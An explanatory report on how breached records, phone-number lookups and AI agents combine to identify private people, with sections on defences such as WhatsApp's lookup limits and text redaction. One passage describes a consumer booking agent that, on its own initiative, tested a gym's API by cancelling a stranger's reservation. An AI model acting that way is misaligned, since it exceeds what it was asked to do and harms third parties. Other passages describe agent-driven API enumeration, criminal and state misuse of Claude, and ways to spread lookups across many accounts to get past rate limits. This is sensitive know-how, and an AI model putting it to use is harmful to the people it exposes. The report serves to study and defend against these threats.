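That is a lot after six years, especially since many accounts close quickly. In the United States, WhatsApp was losing about 4% of its accounts each month. If every account were equally likely to close, only about 5% would last six years. Yet 19.2 million of the roughly 32 million US numbers in the leak, or 60%, had accounts in 2025. Most of the turnover probably comes from short-lived accounts, while people who have had a number for years tend to keep it, even when they change phone companies.

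Some of the active numbers are less useful to a fraudster because phone companies reassigned them after they were abandoned, and the new owners use WhatsApp. The share of leaked records that still lead to the right person on WhatsApp must therefore be below 58%. Nobody knows how far below, because the researchers counted numbers and, for ethical reasons, did not analyse individuals.

Enumeration produces numbers without names, but the leak can also be used to add names to them. It supplies names for 281 million numbers, about 8% of all WhatsApp accounts, and for 39% of accounts in Italy. If people in the leak are as likely as other users to have a public photograph, the two sources together would give a name, a working number and a photograph for about 160 million people.

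### Why old leaks keep their value

A database key is a value that identifies one record, such as a customer number. Phone numbers and email addresses work as keys across unrelated databases because people give the same ones to their bank, their dentist and a pet shop. Passwords and home addresses go out of date faster, but an old record that contains a current phone number can still lead to newer records.

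In Fellegi and Sunter's method, two records that both had the surname Vesely gained 14.1 bits. Suppose that 60% of people keep their phone number between two records, and that two unrelated records share one by chance once in 10 million. Agreement on the number then adds log2(0.6/0.0000001), or about 22.5 bits. In a file of a million customers, that alone turns odds of a million to one against a match into 6 to 1 in favour. Disagreement subtracts only 1.3 bits, because many people change their number.

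In 2010, Balduzzi and colleagues used the friend-finding features of eight social networks to look up 10.4 million email addresses from a breach. Three of the networks returned phone numbers, among other details.

In January 2024, someone did much the same to Trello, a project-planning service. According to TechRadar's *Millions of Trello user accounts leaked online* (2024), the person submitted more than 500 million email addresses to a Trello API and got back 15,115,516 accounts, with full names. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, reports in *Trello Data Breach* that the addresses came from earlier breaches. Trello said that no unauthorised access had occurred, which was true in a sense, since the API returned results to anyone who queried it. But an address such as "greyhounds77" that had no name attached in the old leak might now have one.

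At most 3% of the addresses matched, but that matters little when each query costs almost nothing and there are plenty of addresses to try. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed* describes a single collection with 1,957,476,021 different email addresses and 1.3 billion different passwords.

### One row, one lookup, one web page

Suppose the pet shop's stolen file includes mobile numbers. The breeder, who still wants to know who wrote the forum post, searches the file for greyhound owners in the city and finds a row that might describe the person who wrote it.

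| Source | What it contains | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pet shop's file, nine years old | H. Vesely, 8 Weir Street, a mobile number, two greyhound coats | A number to look up |
| WhatsApp lookup, today | An account with a photograph of a woman and two greyhounds, and the text "On nights, please don't ring" | The number works, and its owner works nights |
| Hospital's staff page | Hanna Vesely, night nurse, with a photograph of the same woman | A full name and a workplace |

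Together, the shop's row, the lookup and the staff page give the breeder a way to ring Hanna at home during the day, when she is asleep. The shop's row alone didn't show who H. Vesely was or whether the number still worked, the lookup returned no name, and the staff page has no phone number.

They don't confirm that she still lives in Weir Street. The address is nine years old, and she could have moved and kept her number, so a breeder who goes there may frighten a new tenant. But if a food-delivery company's customer file has also leaked, the breeder can search it for the same mobile number and may find her current address.

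The join fails if Hanna gave up the number and the phone company reassigned it. The photograph would then probably show a stranger, and a careful investigator would stop. If the account had no photograph, the breeder might send threats to the number's new owner by mistake.

### What an agent could add

Gegenhuber and colleagues used ordinary programs, not a language model, to generate the numbers, query WhatsApp and compare the results with the Facebook leak. Running a model on each number would only have slowed the work, and at a hundredth of a cent per number it would have cost $6.3 million.

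The study needed several skilled people, but agents can do much of their work. When too few accounts came back for Brazil and Mexico, the researchers had to notice, find out why and change the program. They also had to write code to read the Facebook leak, which came in 105 archives with no consistent layout or text encoding. An agent can write such code, run it, read the error messages and try again.

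An agent can also link records whose fields don't quite match. One company may list Hanna as "VESELY H" and another as "Hana Veselá", with her street abbreviated in one file and misspelt in the other. Language models have already matched film ratings in a study by Ko and colleagues and raw forum posts in one by Lermen and colleagues.

Combining the data in Weir Street also required someone to decide what to do next. A mobile number suggested a lookup, the photograph and the night shifts suggested an animal hospital, and an out-of-date address suggested another leak. A fixed program would work only if its programmer had foreseen each step, while an agent can choose the steps as it goes.

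Even with a better model, an agent can't look anything up if services such as WhatsApp reject its queries. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, describes access to reliable databases and lookup services as necessary for investigations by agents.

### Evidence from agents that found open interfaces

No published study seems to have measured an agent enumerating a phone lookup service, or counted an agent's mistakes when linking people across a large breach corpus. The closest evidence comes from companies that sell security testing and from one accident.

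The most detailed case is in *The Red Agent POV* by Wiz, a cloud-security company. Wiz gave its agent only the web address of an airline. The agent read the code the airline's website sends to every visitor, found the API behind the site and obtained an anonymous session of the type meant for browsing flight schedules. It then listed the API's nearly one thousand operations and noticed that some accepted a plain booking number.

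The airline numbered its bookings in sequence, and the API didn't check whether the person asking had a right to see them. The agent guessed a number and got a customer's complete booking. It then tried 20 consecutive numbers and got the names, contact details, billing addresses and itineraries of 20 different customers. Further queries returned dates of birth and partly masked card numbers. Wiz reports that all this took 15 minutes without human guidance, and that the exposed records covered two years of travel.

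The agent had therefore found an enumerable interface and worked out how to exploit it, which used to require a specialist. It stopped at a sample, so the case doesn't show an agent copying a whole database, although a simple loop would have copied the rest. Wiz chose to publish this one success and doesn't say how many other sites its agent examined without finding anything, so the case shows that an agent can do this but not how often it would succeed.

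The airline's fault also differs from WhatsApp's because a booking system has no reason to show one customer's trip to another, while contact discovery is designed to give users information about other people. A permission check would have fixed the airline's fault. The airline's sequence was also easier to exploit, since all 20 guesses returned a customer, compared with about 1 in 18 for Gegenhuber and colleagues.

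Strobes, another security-testing company, says one of its agents made a similar discovery. Anyone could submit national identity numbers to a pension fund's system and learn who was a member. The company does not say how the agent found this or how many numbers it tried.

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes the accidental case, in which nobody had asked for a security test. An Australian called Andrew told a consumer agent to book gym classes for him. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent reported that the gym's API did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person at the top of the list. It changed one stranger's booking and did not enumerate any users, but Andrew, who can't write a query, had found an interface that would probably have let him cancel everyone's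 reservations.

There is even less evidence on breach records. *Tracking What Works* (2026) reports that millions of infostealer logs are in circulation and describes earlier defensive research that used language models to extract structured information from them, in order to learn how the malware had reached its victims. A model that can extract the name of a fake download from a messy log can presumably extract an email address too, but it would still have to work out whose address it is, which is harder.

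Paleka and colleagues' agent comes closest to carrying out the whole chain, since it could search leaks and follow what it found to other sources. But its score in the contest with the investigators covers all its sources, so it doesn't measure how many of the answers depended on an old leak.

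## Reported use by harassers, criminals and governments

Since at least October 2025, people outside research laboratories have connected language models to leaked data to find individuals. Some of the clearest evidence comes from an anonymous internet forum whose members organise harassment campaigns. One of their main tactics is doxxing, publishing someone's name, address or other private details so that others can threaten or stalk them.

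### Dossiers made on a harassment forum

Members of the forum have built several AI doxxing tools, according to *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*, an overview by Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe websites. Antipov, who covered the company's earlier findings, reports at least three. The builders connected existing models to other people's leak databases and search services instead of training their own. A user can type in a name and get back email addresses, accounts and locations.

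The first tool could search for many people at once and estimate a person's location from their computer's network address. Its author shared it on the forum and asked for bug reports. Members tried it on real targets and suggested features, which the author gradually added. In March 2026 a member announced another tool, billed as a fully autonomous agent that could produce a complete dossier from a single request. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals.

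Those four reports show that people have used such tools on real targets, but not how often the tools succeed. The claim of full autonomy comes from the forum member who built the tool. It is plausible, because Paleka and colleagues built a fully autonomous agent, but the forum member's tool may be much worse than theirs.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. A leak database already returns records to anyone who types in a name. A model could help decide which records concern the same person and what to search for next, but forum members have warned one another that models mix people up and invent details. Even in the volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false. A wrong address in one of the forum's reports could send stalkers, or armed police responding to a hoax call, to a stranger's home.

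Harassers were combining exposed data by hand long before they had AI tools. Open Measures also saw members combine old details, such as birthdays, relatives and approximate locations, to identify new targets, but it doesn't say whether they used a model. The tools let members who never learned to search leaks do so, and probably save experienced doxxers time.

Antipov reports that people have mentioned the tools on a second forum and in a chat channel, and concludes that the technology has spread. Open Measures wrote in September 2026 that AI doxxing was still largely limited to the original forum. The accounts could both be accurate, since people can mention the tools without using them. Open Measures sells monitoring of such sites to corporate security teams, so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat. This makes its statement that the tools had seen little spread more credible.

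### One person's search engine

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political aims used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the hacker, apparently working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. One break-in, at a platform for managing political campaigns, yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

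The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine that combined the stolen files with older breaches, including national health identifiers and justice system records. The search engine held tens of millions of rows. The hacktivist published it on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

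The program put phone numbers and national identity numbers into a standard format, since one file may store a number with its country code and another without. It could then cross-reference the files and rank the results. Suppose Hanna Vesely once gave a political party her mobile number and her views on animal welfare, and a clinic's leaked file has the same number next to her address. A search for her name would return both her views and her address, though neither file contains both.

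In the experiments by Lermen and colleagues, a language model compared candidates itself. The hacktivist instead used a model to help write an ordinary program, which can link millions of rows without a model and keeps working if the model's developer closes the hacktivist's account. Matching on shared numbers is an old technique that a good programmer could have implemented without help. Anthropic argues, however, that campaigns on this scale used to require a team. It saw what the hacktivist did with Claude, but nobody knows how much the hacktivist would have managed without it.

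A second French-speaking operator, whom Anthropic connects to a data-theft group, built something similar for profit. The operator's online shop sold stolen payment cards with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. Its software could also search several French breach datasets, including one with about 400,000 telecom records that contained bank account numbers. The operator used access stolen from one of the hacking victims to develop the shop further with Claude, which again helped mainly with programming.

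### Sorting the contents of stolen logs

A thief with thousands of infostealer logs has to decide whose log is worth opening. The thief may not need to identify anyone, because each log already concerns one computer and usually one person.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude to profile malware victims from the system information and lists of visited websites that the malware had copied. Claude sorted the sites into categories such as social media and games, ranked them by number of visits and produced a profile of the victim's behaviour. The person showed off the results on a Russian-speaking hacking forum. Anthropic doesn't say how many victims' logs were processed or whether anyone used a profile to commit a further crime.

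A simple script with a list of well-known websites could do much of this sorting. With a model, a thief can also interpret sites that aren't on the list and work out what a combination of them suggests. A blackmailer would learn far more, for example, from seeing a fertility clinic's login page, a loan comparison site and a divorce lawyer's contact form together than from any one of them alone. The thief could have worked this out by reading the log, so the model mainly saved time, though few thieves would have read ten thousand logs themselves.

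In a more serious case from the same report, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and demand payment for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Claude extracted thousands of individual records from the stolen files, including medical and financial ones, and drafted plans for making money from them. One option was to extort the people whose data was in the files. Anthropic's reconstruction of such a plan includes a donor database with contact details and donation histories. The plan is to extort the organisation first, but another option is to threaten to reveal major donors' donations.

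Anthropic describes ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 sent to organisations, and doesn't report that any donor received a threat. But a donor's entry in a stolen database used to be fairly safe if the thief had neither the time nor the interest to read it. A model can now read every entry and propose a use for each one.

### Reading posts and identifying their authors

Most of the government cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involve a lot of reading. The consequences for the people concerned depend on whether the operator was monitoring posts or linking identities. An agency can monitor what people post without learning who they are. Linking identities means establishing that an account, a phone number and a person belong together, which the agency has to do before it can arrest a critic whose posts it has read.

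The table shows six operations, all observed by Anthropic through the operators' use of Claude.

| Operator | What went in | What came out | Whom it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable contractor for the Chinese government | 15 to 30 or more news articles a day | Briefings that scored each item by political sensitivity | Mostly public critics and organisations |
| Commercial surveillance vendor | Social media posts, about 25 at a time | Each author's likely location, social group and politics | Accounts |
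| Iranian security unit | 155,216 tweets | A list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Accounts |
| Chinese religious-affairs intelligence desk | Sources in several languages | Dossiers with birth dates, social media handles and possible leverage | People chosen in advance |
| Iran-linked group | An existing list of targets in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Profiles of hundreds of people | People chosen in advance |
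| Chinese operator seeking Uyghurs in Syria | Messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Profiles connecting people's identities across platforms | People found in the messages |

The first three operations were mostly monitoring. The religious-affairs desk and the Iran-linked group started with names, as Paleka and colleagues did, and had to decide which online records belonged to each name. The Syrian case is the only one in which Anthropic says Claude itself matched identities across platforms, and it gives no figure for how often the matches were right.

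The Syrian case is also the strongest example of AI giving an operator a new ability. The operator couldn't speak Arabic, but Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they came in and checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, especially those with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. A man's complaint about money in one chat and a mention of his mother in another may both be harmless, but together they suggest how he could be bribed and threatened. A security service could have hired an Arabic speaker, so the ability was new to this operator but not to the state. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

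The vendor seems to have used Claude to replace labour. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a brochure from leaked Colombian military files in which the vendor already advertised much the same capabilities. Anthropic caught the new platform during its pilot and found no sign that the vendor had used the platform's later stages on real targets.

Anthropic reports that the religious-affairs desk's work, which once occupied many teams of analysts, is now done by a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Even 2,000 a month would be more than 60 a day, too many for one office to check carefully. If these dossiers contain errors at a rate similar to that in the volunteers' dossiers, officials are acting on false claims about some of the people investigated.

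Monitoring can do harm without linking any data. In another Chinese case, an operator whom Anthropic connects to a police academy got Claude to write guidance on suppressing ten named private citizens whose identities the police already knew. The guidance sorted them by the action to take, such as stopping them from submitting petitions, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements.

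Anthropic also found a network it connected to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, that had collected posts from more than 500 social media channels. The network sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, probably to tailor propaganda to them. Both the government and its opponents could therefore profile someone in Tehran who criticises the government online.

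### Tools that do the linking

A second Iranian unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude for programming. The unit built software to identify users of a messaging app and to find the person behind a phone number. It also built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected people's identities from social networks in bulk. Anthropic reports that Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of this software.

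Both Iranian units fed a central case-management system. Each person's file had room for a national identity number, beliefs, a criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". The larger unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those profiles Claude helped to produce.

The largest system in the report is in Mali. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can check people against the national biometric register. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model. At the consultant's request, the dossier component doesn't require a warrant.

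The platform can also recognise a person's voice across SIM cards, so the first call from a new card bought to avoid surveillance may link it to the old one. The long-lasting WhatsApp keys that Gegenhuber and colleagues found posed a similar danger, but a person can get rid of those by replacing the phone.

Claude did the work of an engineering team for Mali's government, through one consultant with one subscription. The government didn't need an AI company to get access to the country's phone networks. A model running on the government's own machines produces the dossiers, so closing the consultant's account ended Claude's help with programming but didn't shut down the platform. Anthropic can describe the platform's design in detail but can't see how many dossiers the intelligence service requests, or about whom.

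### What intelligence agencies reveal about themselves

Agencies that use their own systems leave even less evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International concluded that they "appear" to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data, and that the AI can "likely" map relationships, track and predict movements and pick out intelligence targets. The group inferred this from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements, and focused on the United Kingdom.

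Intelligence agencies' public statements about their use of AI are vague. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, the American and British foreign intelligence services, said they used AI for tasks ranging from summarising to finding important information "in a sea of data". That could mean linking millions of identities or just slightly better search. Government spending is easier to document. In 2025 the British government gave a fund that invests in security technology another £330 million over four years, though the money is for technologies that "may" include AI.

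Privacy International also cites press reports from early 2025 about an American programme that used AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students. The government already had the students' names from their visas, so the programme's main task was to find and judge what they had written. A student could lose their visa if the programme matched them to someone else's account.

This evidence makes it very likely that intelligence agencies use AI to analyse personal data, but it doesn't show how well their systems identify people or whether they do anything human analysts couldn't. Privacy International suspects that most agencies around the world use AI with few safeguards. Its reasoning is plausible, but the group is extrapolating from one country whose agencies are largely closed to inspection.

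### Why investigators check the results by hand

Journalists and corporate investigators use many of the same sources but are more open about their methods. A reviewer of more than 150 OSINT tools told Indicator, a publication that covers online investigation, that no single tool can do everything. In the reviewer's experience, reliable results come from combining several tools with manual techniques and careful cross-checking.

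The review's team is building an AI system to maintain its catalogue of sources. The system will regularly check that each source still exists and update the description if something has changed. If it makes a mistake, an investigator wastes a few minutes on a dead link, which is less harmful and easier to notice than a wrongly linked account in a dossier.

404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes a website that promises to find every comment a YouTube user has left and have an AI guess where the person lives, which languages they speak and what their politics are. The developer says it is for police, but anyone can sign up. The guesses may be good or nearly worthless, and a customer who doesn't already know where the commenter lives can't tell whether the AI guessed correctly.

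An advertisement is therefore weak evidence of what a tool can do, though it is better evidence of demand. Even when a tool guesses wrong, a harasser who believes the guess can still act on it.

### Requests that reached Anthropic by accident

Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found and says they aren't typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Nobody outside the company knows how many accounts it investigated, how many ordinary doxxing requests it left out or how many it missed. An increase in published cases from one year to the next could mean more misuse or a bigger investigations team.

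Users can also switch to downloadable models, which they can run without any outside company seeing their requests. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse in the report involved Claude models below Anthropic's most capable classes, so a downloadable model may be good enough for sorting posts or writing a matching program. The Malian dossiers came from a downloadable model.

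Two cases became known only because Anthropic received requests from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic says the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models.

Some of these users were engineers working on a case-management system for a city police force in China. One had built a tool that used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person to find out whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from a video archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

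The police tool links identities by a number that every citizen has, which doesn't require a language model. In the Chengdu case, the authorities had already singled the person out and used the model to interpret the person's movements. An analyst could do that for one person but could hardly do it for everyone the cameras record.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot, so independent confirmation of its account would be valuable. If the account is right, it gives a rare but narrow view of how customers use another company's model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them involved surveillance. Anthropic would have had no record of either case if the two companies had answered their customers themselves.

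## Limits set by services and data publishers

Someone who runs a downloadable model can ignore its developer's rules but still needs data to combine. Lookup services and organisations that publish records can limit what they supply, whichever model is used.

### How WhatsApp now counts lookups

Gegenhuber and colleagues, who found 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts by trying phone numbers, first warned Meta in September 2024 that its servers hardly limited queries. Meta marked a second report as a duplicate and closed a third as "not applicable". On 30 August 2025, five days before the researchers planned to publish, Meta asked them to wait. By early October it had introduced new limits, and the researchers helped confirm in a retest that their original method no longer worked.

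The main new limit caps how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account. This targets scrapers, whose queries are nearly all about new people. A cap on total queries would also block people who chat with the same 300 friends all day.

To count different people exactly, WhatsApp would have to store a list of everyone each user has looked up, which would itself be sensitive. It estimates the count instead. In a simple version of the technique, each user has a row of 1,000 bits, all set to zero. A formula converts any phone number into a position in the row, and looking up that number sets the bit there to one. Looking it up again changes nothing. If a share *z* of the bits is still zero, the estimated number of different people is

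−1,000 × ln(*z*).

With 368 zeros left, the estimate is about 1,000 people. WhatsApp also feeds its estimates into machine-learning models meant to recognise scrapers early, so that it can limit them more tightly than other users.

A WhatsApp vice-president said in the University of Vienna's announcement that the study had confirmed the "immediate efficacy" of the defences. The retest supports this claim only for five sessions on one university server. Gegenhuber and colleagues don't report how many numbers they could still check, or whether anyone tried spreading the queries over thousands of accounts.

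### Sixty-three million account-days

The study's full list had 63.17 billion candidate numbers. At 100 million checks an hour, checking them all would take 632 hours, or about 26 days. If WhatsApp allowed each account 1,000 checks a day (an assumed figure, since the real limits aren't public), the same list would take 63.17 million account-days. The table shows how long different numbers of accounts would take to check the full list, or only the 488 million numbers from the Facebook leak.

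| Accounts used | Full list | Numbers in the Facebook leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173,000 years | 1,340 years |
| 1,000 | 173 years | 16 months |
| 100,000 | 21 months | 5 days |

A daily limit stops a lone researcher but not someone with a large stock of accounts, because each account that makes 1,000 checks a day looks like a person with a big address book. To catch the operator, WhatsApp has to link the accounts, perhaps by noticing that they share a network address or check phone numbers in sequence. The operator can hide these signs by using many networks and shuffling the list of numbers.

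A lifetime limit is harder to get around by waiting. If each account could look up only 10,000 different numbers in total, checking the full generated list would take 6.3 million accounts, however slowly they worked. At an assumed €0.20 per account, that would cost about €1.3 million. Checking the Facebook numbers would take 48,800 accounts and cost less than €10,000. It would also attract less attention, because about half of those numbers have WhatsApp accounts, compared with about 1 in 18 on the generated list.

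Limits can block legitimate users too. A clinic that messages thousands of clients may look up more people in a month than most users do in ten years, and Gegenhuber and colleagues warn services against blocking such users by mistake. WhatsApp says its tailored limits preserve normal use, but there are no published figures for wrongful blocks.

None of this hinders Hanna Vesely's breeder, who already has her mobile number from the pet shop's stolen file and needs only one lookup.

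### Giving away less per lookup

That one lookup was useful because it returned a photograph of Hanna with her dogs and a note about her night shifts. WhatsApp now limits how many photographs and "about" texts one user can view, even when their owners show them to everyone. The limit exempts business accounts because customers need to recognise them. WhatsApp has also stopped revealing when a user last changed their photograph, and has fixed the fault that let some Android phones keep an old encryption key after a change of number.

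The messaging app Signal goes further by encrypting each user's name and photograph with a key that the user's phone shares only with chosen contacts. Someone who looks up a stranger's number learns that it has an account but doesn't see the photograph. This also means that an honest user can't check the photograph before writing to a number that may be out of date.

Signal also lets users prevent others from finding them by phone number and share a username instead. This works only if the server gives the same reply for a hidden account as for a number with no account, since a reply like "this user is hidden" would confirm that the account exists. The setting also prevents old friends who have only the number from finding the user, so a company trying to grow its app has a reason to leave it off by default.

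Usernames are harder to enumerate than phone numbers if people choose them at random. There are 2.8 trillion eight-character combinations of letters and digits, so even with 3.5 billion accounts, only 1 guess in 800 would find one. But people choose names they can remember and use them on several sites. If Hanna used "greyhounds77" everywhere, it could link her records across databases just as her phone number does.

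### Private lookups and whom they protect

A user who uploads an address book also tells the service whom they know. Private set intersection (PSI) is a way for two parties to find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version works like this:

1. The phone scrambles each contact's number with a secret key and sends the results to the server.
2. The server scrambles them again with its own secret key and sends them back.
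3. The server also scrambles its list of registered numbers with its key and sends that. The phone scrambles this list again with its own key.
4. The order of the two scramblings makes no difference, so a contact who has an account has the same value in both lists.

With private set intersection (PSI), the server never sees the contacts, so it can't learn that someone keeps a divorce lawyer's number. But PSI doesn't require the contacts to be real. A program can submit 50,000 invented numbers, learn which ones have accounts and repeat with another 50,000. Gegenhuber and colleagues point out that even versions designed to withstand cheating let a user submit a different list each time, so a service still has to limit the size and number of lists.

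PSI can also make those limits harder to set. If the phone uses a new key for every lookup, the server can't tell whether a user is checking the same 300 friends again or 300 strangers, and WhatsApp's counter depends on that distinction. The scrambled list of accounts is also a lot to send to a phone, even when compressed. At 32 bytes per account, a list of 3.5 billion accounts would take up 112 gigabytes uncompressed.

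Have I Been Pwned uses a simpler method to let people check whether a password has leaked. The user's computer converts the password into a hash, a string of 40 characters from which the password is hard to recover, and sends only the first five characters. The site returns the rest of every leaked hash that starts with those five, and the computer checks whether the user's hash is among them. There are 1,048,576 possible prefixes, so a collection of 1.3 billion passwords would have an average of about 1,240 under each. The site's operator doesn't learn which password the user checked or whether it had leaked.

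This method protects the person who asks. It doesn't stop anyone from collecting the whole list, but leaked passwords identify almost nobody without names or email addresses attached. If WhatsApp used the same method, it would expose every registered phone number. Each query would return the hashes of about 3,300 registered numbers, and about a million queries would return them all. Since there are only 63 billion plausible numbers, a computer could hash every one and match the results to the list.

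A service can protect the people in its records by showing each result only to the person it concerns. Have I Been Pwned does this for breaches of especially sensitive sites, where users must prove that an email address is theirs before they can see its results. A messaging app can't use this rule for contact discovery, because its users are looking for other people.

### Redaction tested against agents

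The usual way to anonymize text is to run software that finds and masks names, places, organisations and dates. Wen and Li tested Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool of this type, on 143 synthetic interviews sampled from those in which at least one model had already identified the speaker. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. Average accuracy across 12 combinations of models and settings fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and the best combination still identified 85.3% of the speakers.

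The tool mostly failed because the revealing parts weren't names. The sentence "I've done nights with animals for nine years, and before that I sang professionally" contains nothing for it to mask except perhaps a length of time. Paraphrasing the masked text brought average accuracy down to 45.9%. Wen and Li also used records of what earlier agents had searched for to train a small model to mark identifying passages. Removing those passages changed 2.64% of the characters and reduced accuracy to 35.1%.

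Li and colleagues took a similar approach with AURA, a system that rewrites interviews. A model with web search first lists details that could identify the speaker, beyond standard ones such as age and occupation. Another model then rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details. AURA compares the two versions to find the passages that needed changing. It writes several replacements for only those passages and picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties by usefulness.

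The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews they had found to be identifiable. They used three models with web search to try to identify the speakers again, and the table gives the range of results. "Useful content" is the share of pairs of facts, such as a speaker's job and an opinion the speaker gave, that survived.

| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
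| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier system that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Asking a model to rewrite text carefully, with instructions on what to change and what to preserve, was barely more effective than masking names. Brief instructions protected more people, apparently because the model kept less of the original text. Replacing words at random has a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at the strictest setting it left nothing researchers could use.

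AURA has the best balance of the methods in the table, though it loses about a quarter of the useful content. If Hanna gave an interview about the hospital's rota software, AURA might describe her as "an experienced carer who works shifts". A researcher could still learn that she distrusts the software, but not that night staff at animal hospitals do. The small sample also makes the results uncertain, since even 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

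### Open release and controlled access

A publisher can test redaction only against models that exist at the time. On the interviews that Presidio had masked, GPT-4.1 mini identified 26.6% of the speakers. GPT-5.6 Terra, released 15 months later, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting. If the publisher has put the files online by then, other people have copies that it can't redact.

Anthropic publicly released all 1,250 of its interviews on the grounds that the participants had consented. But Li points out that the AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". A participant could reasonably have taken this as a promise of anonymity. Li and colleagues advise publishers to tell participants about the remaining risk and to test a dataset against several models before releasing it.

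The alternative is controlled access. Researchers apply to use the data, and the publisher can keep it on its own servers, record how they use it and withdraw permission. Wen and Li chose controlled access for their interviews. They have withheld the transcripts and the answers, and plan a service that will let other researchers run tests without seeing who the interviews describe.

Controlled access slows research and lets the publisher decide who can check its work. Outsiders discovered the weakness in Anthropic's redaction because they could download the interviews without asking permission. If the company had had to approve each project, it might have rejected one that aimed to identify participants. The argument for control is still strong for detailed interviews, because a publisher can lift restrictions later but can't take back data it has already released openly.

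Forums have less choice. Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective way to protect anonymized tables was not to release them, and argue that releasing text should now be reconsidered in a similar way, though they acknowledge that text is what makes online communities valuable. A dog forum could hinder bulk copying by requiring a login to read old threads, but newcomers would no longer find Hanna's advice through a search engine.

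### What individuals can do

WhatsApp users can hide their photograph and "about" text. Gegenhuber and colleagues name only one other option for individuals: leaving WhatsApp and messaging their contacts there from another app. As far as they know, messaging WhatsApp users from another app is possible only in the European Union, and with limited features.

爱范儿 recommends deleting unused accounts, but no experiment described so far has tested this on real people. Deleting an account should help when it is the only page that connects a pseudonym with a name, since agents mostly fail if their searches don't return the right person. It can't remove an old customer record from a collection of breached data.

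There is stronger evidence for keeping identities separate. In the film experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the pipeline linked far fewer accounts that shared one film than accounts that shared ten. Using a separate email address and phone number for each service would also prevent simple joins between leaked files. But Hanna is useful on the forum because she talks about her own dogs and her work with animals, and she would have to leave out much of what she knows to separate her two identities properly.

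Wen and Li found that false details can mislead an agent, but when they changed facts in the 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the speaker in 99 of them. False details may also point to someone else. In the main experiment, when the right name appeared in the search results but the model answered wrongly, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. Someone who invents a different city and employer could send a harasser to a person who really lives and works there.

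### A fictitious girlfriend

Paleka and colleagues tested decoys on one volunteer. 爱范儿 reports that the team planted small, reversible falsehoods online to mislead the dossier agent or make it waste money. They thanked a nonexistent girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, altered a birth year and home town on social media, and changed the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

The agent compared these claims with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was engaging in light, deliberate obfuscation. Only the claim about the girlfriend had a noticeable effect. It made the agent spend about 5% more of its budget on checking, which would be about $5 for a dossier at the average price of $100.

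A test on one person proves very little, because it would fail 1 time in 20 even if decoys fooled the agent for 95% of people. This volunteer had also published a paper and had a LinkedIn profile, so the agent may have had plenty of true records to compare with the false ones. Decoys might work better for someone with little information online, or if there were more of them and they agreed with one another. Wen and Li's false details probably worked better because they replaced the true ones in the text, whereas true information about the volunteer was still available elsewhere.

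The result shows one way decoys can backfire. An employer who reads that an applicant has been planting false information may think worse of the applicant than if the dossier had given the right birth year. Altered internship dates could look like an attempt to deceive employers, even if the applicant only meant to confuse an agent.

### Three ordinary requests

Nobody at the pet shop notices when the breeder's agent finds Hanna's row, because the agent is reading a stolen copy of the file. WhatsApp receives one query about her number, from an account that has looked up perhaps forty people. The hospital's web server records a visit to the staff page that could have come from someone choosing a vet.

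This lookup would still work if WhatsApp cut its limits to a tenth. The harm comes from combining the three answers, and each organisation sees at most the request it received. The hospital can't judge how much its staff page reveals unless somebody there knows about the shop's file and the dog forum.

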